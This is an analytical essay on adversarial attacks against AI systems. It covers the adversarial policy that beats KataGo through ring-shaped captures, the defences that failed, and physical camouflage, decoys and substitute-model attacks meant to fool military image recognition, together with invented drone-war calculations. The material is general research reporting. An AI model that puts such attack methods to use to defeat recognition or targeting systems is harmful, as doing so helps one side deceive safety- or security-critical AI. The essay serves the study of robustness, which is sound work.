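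The adversary began with random moves and learned only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. Later they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits a move.

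The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. A person might have passed in the same position, because human players agree at the end which stones to count as captured. But the researchers used a scoring rule that was common in KataGo's training, so unfamiliar rules do not explain the losses.

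They then changed KataGo so that it passed only when passing could not affect the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version. The researchers repeated the training and got a second adversary with a completely different method, which also beat the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
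| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Training the second adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Training KataGo took at least 15,900, so the attack used at most 14 per cent as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 per cent of games against the changed KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary played only a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total, but each game took a lot of computing because the researchers had to run KataGo's search as well.

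### The ring

The second adversary wins by capturing one very large group. In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary plays white and opens so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passes 90 per cent before move 10.

On move 20 the adversary starts a small cluster of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the cluster, and its stones form a closed ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly builds a second wall around the ring, while KataGo plays elsewhere. The ring now has the adversary's white stones inside and outside it, and fewer and fewer empty points next to it.

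KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. Even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. After that, both the ring and the game were lost, though play went on for another 109 moves. In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, and often until the very last move.

To check that the ring itself causes the mistake, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring without changing the winner or the best next moves, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble judging whether a ring-shaped group is safe, and such groups are very rare in normal games.

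The researchers also looked at how much search KataGo would need to avoid losing. They took ten games that it had lost to a less trained adversary with 1,600 visits a move, and went back to its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary set its traps earlier, so KataGo's last chance came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this adversary with a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

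### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

The adversary is a poor Go player overall. One of the researchers, a novice, won both games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, where it ranked at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 games. So the adversary loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

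People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a customised KataGo unconnected to the researchers. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

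Pelrine could beat a version of KataGo even after giving it a head start of nine stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo. Shin won their match in July 2026 by two games to one, which produced headlines like PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. His two extra stones in each game were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and he had five hours a game while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game badly and won the others by protecting his early lead. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the last game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, so he seems to have won by ordinary good play.

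Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People who had learned the adversary's method did better than the adversary. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when the program used 100,000 visits a move, and others beat several more programs.

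### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with a ring. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring.

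FAR.AI, the non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked, then tested defences more systematically. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three of them:

- **Practice on known traps.** They attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had had over twice as much practice on ring positions as the version of May 2023.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
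- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table gives the results, with those of Wang and colleagues for May 2023:

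| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| | | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
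| | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against some new attack. Nearly all the successful attacks used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and what they enclosed. A person who understands one can deal with the others, but KataGo seems to have to learn each kind separately.

The exception is the gift attack, which *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then tries to capture back. The rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position, and the delay lets the adversary rescue a group that had seemed lost. The rule against repetition rarely decides a game, which may be why KataGo did not learn to allow for it here. The trap is only a few moves deep, so more search protects KataGo from it better than from the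 rings.

The defences still had some effect. The original adversary won 82 per cent of games against the 2022 version of KataGo with a million visits, and none of the later attacks on KataGo won as often, even when it had only a tenth as many visits. The newly trained adversary nearly always lost once the nine-round KataGo had 4,096 visits. However, training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train that version of KataGo, and 512 visits are enough for superhuman play.

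The vision transformer also failed, so the design of the network is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring strange positions. All the affected programs appear to have learned in much the same way.

Stopping a known attack takes less computing than developing it, which gives the defender an advantage. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. But to beat the retrained KataGo, each new adversary needed only one kind of ring that the training had missed.

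### Where robustness stands in 2026

Researchers have since looked for ways to find blind spots that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) describes a method called MADRID and presents it as faster and more general than the attack on KataGo. MADRID searches directly for a varied set of situations in which a game-playing system does badly, without training an opponent. This could help defenders most, because they can practise from any position they like, whereas an attacker still has to bring the position about during a game.

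Tseng and colleagues also proposed training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, and letting it keep learning while someone tries to exploit it. Related methods have worked in other games. For example, DeepNash learned the board game Stratego through a form of self-play designed to approach an unexploitable strategy, even though Stratego's tree of possible games is far larger than Go's. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods makes a superhuman Go program safe from new attacks.

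In late August 2026, KataGo's volunteers began switching its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. It is unclear whether the new networks still misjudge rings. The 2024 vision transformer did, and KataGo still learns by self-play, so the change of design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem. Four years of practice on ring positions may have helped more. A fair test would need an adversary trained against the new networks, because KataGo has already learned to beat the old adversaries.

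### What made the attack possible

The Go attacks show that a system can be far better than any human in normal play and still lose most of its games to an opponent designed to beat it. How far this applies outside Go is less certain. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because each player has few legal moves and the programs constantly train against an opponent. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in messier settings.

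Four conditions helped the attackers:

- They could play as many practice games as they could pay for, and the adversary needed about a million.
- The target was fixed. KataGo did not learn from its losses during the attack, so a trick that worked once kept working.
- The rules were clear. A computer could play out every game exactly as in a real match and say who had won.
- Failure was free. The adversary could lose game after game without any penalty and without warning its opponent.

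An army looking for blind spots in an enemy's AI would probably lack most of these advantages. But the attackers needed them mainly to find the weakness. After that, Pelrine could learn the method from game records and use it against programs he had never practised on. Keeping a program private protects it only partly, because an attacker may be able to practise on a similar public one. The ring attack also works on Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt, which are both private.

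## Whether blind spots could offset a lead in war

An *offset* is a way for a weaker side to cancel an advantage it can't match. Amateurs who learned one trick beat the Go program KataGo, and a country behind in AI might hope to beat a stronger army in a similar way.

For a blind spot to offset a lead in war, the weaker side must find one in the stronger army's AI and exploit it at a moment that matters, before the enemy can repair the fault or switch to other means. Armies at war have few of the advantages that helped the Go attackers, such as unlimited practice against a fixed target, though they don't always need them.

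### Disguises in the field

The best-known case comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A team of Marines spent six days helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, train a robot to detect people. Business Insider reports that eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind fir branches. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, they needed only a day to work out that they should avoid looking like people.

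The robot was an experimental system with little training, so the story is weak evidence about finished weapons. But it shows that people can find a blind spot by guessing, without a computer or any knowledge of how the system works. Like the Go attackers, though, the people who fooled the robot lost nothing when an attempt failed.

Russia has tried similar tricks in its war with Ukraine. In 2023 its air force began laying tyres on the wings of bombers. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that this was meant to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images, according to TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Russia also painted fake jets on its airfields. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024) said they were probably meant to attract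 drones that use simple cameras to recognise the shape of an aircraft. Neither account shows that the trick made a weapon miss.

The side that builds the recognition system can prepare too. Before its drone strikes on Russian bombers in June 2025, Ukraine used aircraft at a museum in Poltava to train AI to recognise them, according to *Inside Ukraine's AI drone strike* by United24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found destroyed and damaged aircraft at four airbases. Ukraine's security service said the AI took over when a drone lost contact with its operator (Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*), so we can't tell from the damage how well the AI would have done alone.

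### Tests on real objects

Researchers have often fooled image recognition by altering digital pictures, but an enemy in the field has to alter a real object. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) compared the two. They designed patterns to confuse three recognition models, using complete knowledge of each model. When they added the patterns to pictures digitally, the models detected almost nothing. They then put printed patterns on and around a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns still confused the models at low heights, but stopped working once the drone was above about 30 metres. To work at the distances from which military aircraft observe targets, a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field.

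Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a disguise that works on 99 per cent of pictures would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, because video shows about 30 pictures a second. That would be enough to track a vehicle. But the calculation treats each picture as a separate test, and neighbouring pictures look nearly the same. A disguise that works on one will probably work on the next, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

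Two tests from 2026 gave different results. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studied printed stickers for vehicle roofs, designed to fool object detectors looking from above. In simulation, the effect varied among the four detectors tested, and no detector did more than 2.6 percentage points worse than it did with a control sticker of the same size. The physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to settle the matter. It could only rule out success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent.

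*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports far higher success for a camouflage that covers a vehicle's whole surface. It fooled three families of recognition models 66 to 73 per cent of the time, from various angles and distances. But the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model, so the tests were very different from a surveillance aircraft viewing a real truck.

An army can't tell from any of this how its own equipment would do. DARPA notes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The SABER programme is the agency's attempt to find out. A team playing the enemy will attack ground vehicles and drones that carry several kinds of sensor, and will get different amounts of information about them,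 according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the programme should last about two years.

An enemy might also use ordinary hacking against the computers around an AI model instead of trying to fool the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that this is often more practical, provided the attacker can get into the network.

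### Searching without the enemy's system

An army usually can't practise attacking its enemy's targeting system, but practising on a substitute may be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time, then attacked it. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and practised on a homemade model, still cut it to 18 per cent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection, at least for a small model and digital pictures.

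Tricks are harder to test in war than in Go. The Go attackers saw the result of every game, but Russia can't easily tell whether a missile missed a bomber because of the tyres. If a disguise fails, the army using it can also lose a vehicle and its crew, and the enemy can get pictures to train its AI on.

Sometimes the enemy's reaction gives the answer. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes working one night in January 2025 in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His unit did not know who held a certain trench, so he made a radio call pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed that the Russians were listening and held the trench. However, Maurin fooled people. He only proposes that automated systems could be deceived in the same way, and he owns a company that makes decoys.

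Timing an attack on a blind spot may be easier than finding one. General Bruno Baratz, who heads the French army's Future Combat Command, wants to deceive an enemy's sensors for long enough to gather a force and attack (Ruitenberg, 2026, *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield*). He needs only what he calls a "temporary vulnerability". But a commander can't choose the height or angle of an enemy drone's view, whereas a Go player can steer the game towards a ring of stones over a hundred moves.

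### How fast the other side can respond

An army that discovers a trick can often train its AI to ignore it. When Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors that hid vehicles from a radar system, its detection score fell from 57 per cent to 32. After they retrained it on pictures with reflectors, the score rose to 56. But *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that flaws in machine learning often can't be patched the way flaws in ordinary software can.

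Retraining removes one trick but may leave many similar ones, as happened with the ring attacks on KataGo. Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* makes the same point about aircraft. Training a recognition model on pictures of tyre-covered bombers can improve it, but Russia can then cover its bombers with something else.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army would need days or weeks to develop a fix, hours to send out new software, and weeks to train people in any new procedures. Noticing the problem could take much longer, because it depends on luck and on how often somebody checks. They compare this to radar and jamming in the Second World War, when the side that was quicker to notice that a device had stopped working, and to replace it, gained the advantage.

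The deceived side can also respond without getting better at spotting the deception. According to press accounts that Maurin cites, about half the drones in Russia's attack swarms have been unarmed decoys that look like armed drones on radar. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. With a $500,000 interceptor, the defender would spend more than 50 times as much as the attacker on every decoy. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost $2,500. At that price it can afford to shoot at everything, so telling decoys from armed drones matters less.

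### The stronger side can search too

The main argument against the idea that blind spots could offset a lead is that the leader's AI will also look for the follower's weaknesses, and will find them faster. The stronger side can also use deception. In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, Trevithick (2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for drones in the army's new concept of operations.

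The leader's advantage is clearest in software. An AI with a copy of a program can test attacks on it any number of times, under the same favourable conditions the Go attackers had.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from turning a known flaw into a working attack. For turning flaws into attacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

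The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to about 2.4 times their 2025 level in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May, just after some of the organisations got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the rise may have come from searching harder. In cURL, a program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One start-up claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate its model.

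A follower with older models may therefore find many of the same flaws as the leader but be worse at using them. Consistent with this, Kimi K3 never turned a known browser flaw into full control when tested.

A newer example comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

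Anthropic (2026) announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, but both plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about a discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it is valid and concerns algorithms in use.

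For now this favours the leader. The American government can decide which systems to protect first and which allies to tell. It has told Britain, while its rivals presumably have only the public statements. But rivals can adopt the newer standards without knowing the details. And since two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third could probably do the same, perhaps within months.

The leader also has a lot of old software to protect. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other essential services had only months to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A weaker country doesn't need the best model to attack a water plant that runs outdated software. Epoch AI concludes that organisations will have to repair flaws much faster. A country with the best models can still be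 slow to make those repairs.

Outside software, the leader's AI would find blind spots harder to discover, because it can't practise on a secret targeting system any more than the follower can. But the Chinese military reportedly buys DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. If China built them into its weapons without many changes, American researchers could search them for blind spots almost as freely as the Go researchers searched KataGo. An army that uses little AI avoids this problem but gives up the benefits of AI, and it still depends on software and encryption.

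### One flaw in a drone fleet

The value of a secret flaw depends heavily on how long the war lasts. Suppose a stronger army sends out 500 attack drones a week, which choose their own targets. Normally 60 per cent of them destroy a vehicle, so the weaker side loses 300 vehicles a week. The weaker side then finds a disguise that the drones' recognition system can't handle, and the success rate falls to 10 per cent, or 50 vehicles a week. (The numbers are invented, and the disguise is far better than the physical tests suggest.)

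If one week decides the war, perhaps because the weaker side has to get its army across a river, the disguise saves that side 250 of the 300 vehicles it would have lost, which could easily determine the outcome.

In a war that lasts a year, the drones would normally destroy 15,600 vehicles. The stronger army updates the recognition system every week, so the disguise works only until somebody notices it and adds it to an update. The table shows how many vehicles the weaker side saves if it has only one disguise, or if it finds a new one every ten weeks:

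| Time until each disguise stops working | One disguise in the year | A new disguise every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 250 (2%) | 1,300 (8%) |
| 2 weeks | 500 (3%) | 2,600 (17%) |
| 8 weeks | 2,000 (13%) | 10,400 (67%) |

One flaw hardly matters in a year-long war if the stronger army fixes it within two weeks. To offset the drones for the whole war, the weaker side would have to find new flaws about as fast as its enemy fixes them. Better AI should help the stronger army fix flaws, so a lead in AI probably matters more in a long war than in the first week.

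The weaker side also can't keep a flaw in reserve indefinitely. If each weekly update has a 5 per cent chance of removing the flaw by accident, the flaw has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten weeks and a 26 per cent chance of lasting half a year. The Go attackers could retest their trick at any time, but an army that tests its disguise on enemy drones may give it away. If it doesn't test, it might plan an offensive around a flaw that has already been removed.

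These calculations favour using a flaw early and all at once. They also assume that the stronger army keeps flying its drones. If its commanders stop trusting the fleet and ground it until engineers find the fault, the surprise will save many more vehicles.

### A second sensor and a human check

Suppose the drones also carry heat sensors, which still detect 70 per cent of the vehicles the drones would have hit without the disguise. The weaker side would then lose 210 vehicles a week instead of 50, and the disguise would save only 90. To save more, the weaker side would need a disguise that works on both cameras and heat sensors. Zhang and colleagues expect combined sensors to defeat most such attacks, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect radar.

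However, different sensors can fail together. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues report that two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. No one was trying to deceive the car. Extra sensors therefore help only if the software combines their results sensibly.

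People can catch mistakes that no sensor would, and anyone who saw the Marines' box could have caught that one. In Ukraine, the operator of an American-made Hornet drone picks a target that AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks by itself, according to RFE/RL. Having a person choose the target protects against decoys better than against disguises, because an operator who looks only at flagged objects can reject a painted jet but will never see a real vehicle that the AI has overlooked.

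Spot checks would help against disguises. In the example, the drones miss an extra 250 vehicles in the first week. If people looked at a random 1 per cent of the footage that the AI had dismissed, that sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of those vehicles. If they looked at 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 22 per cent. Even a little checking could shorten the time a disguise works by weeks, though it would come too late to prevent a surprise on the first day.

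Armies may have less and less time for such checks. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a Washington hearing where critics worried that people can't keep up with AI targeting. An army that slows its AI so people can check it gives up part of the advantage it hoped to gain.

### One model or several

The stronger army could also use different recognition models in different drones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has a disguise that fools a given model. If all the drones use the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole fleet fails. If the army divides the fleet equally among three models with unrelated flaws, the chance that all the drones fail falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least a third of them fail rises to 27 per cent.

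Variety leaves the average loss the same but replaces a small chance of disaster with a larger chance of a setback. This helps an army that is already ahead, because it mainly needs to avoid a sudden defeat.

In practice, different models would share some flaws. The camouflage on the scale model fooled three families of AI models at similar rates, and the ring attack worked on Go programs from different developers. Variety can also make each model worse. When Zhang and colleagues split their training data among three image classifiers, each classified 10 to 12 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single classifier trained on all the data.

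Still, relying on one shared model is riskier, especially if the army uses it for more than drones. If the same model also searches satellite pictures and guides missiles, a single disguise could hide a force from all three. The second sensor and the human analyst would help less if the same model interpreted the sensor's data and chose what the analyst saw. But sharing a model makes repairs easier, because one update fixes every system that uses it. That might justify the risk in the year-long war, but it wouldn't help in the week of the river crossing.
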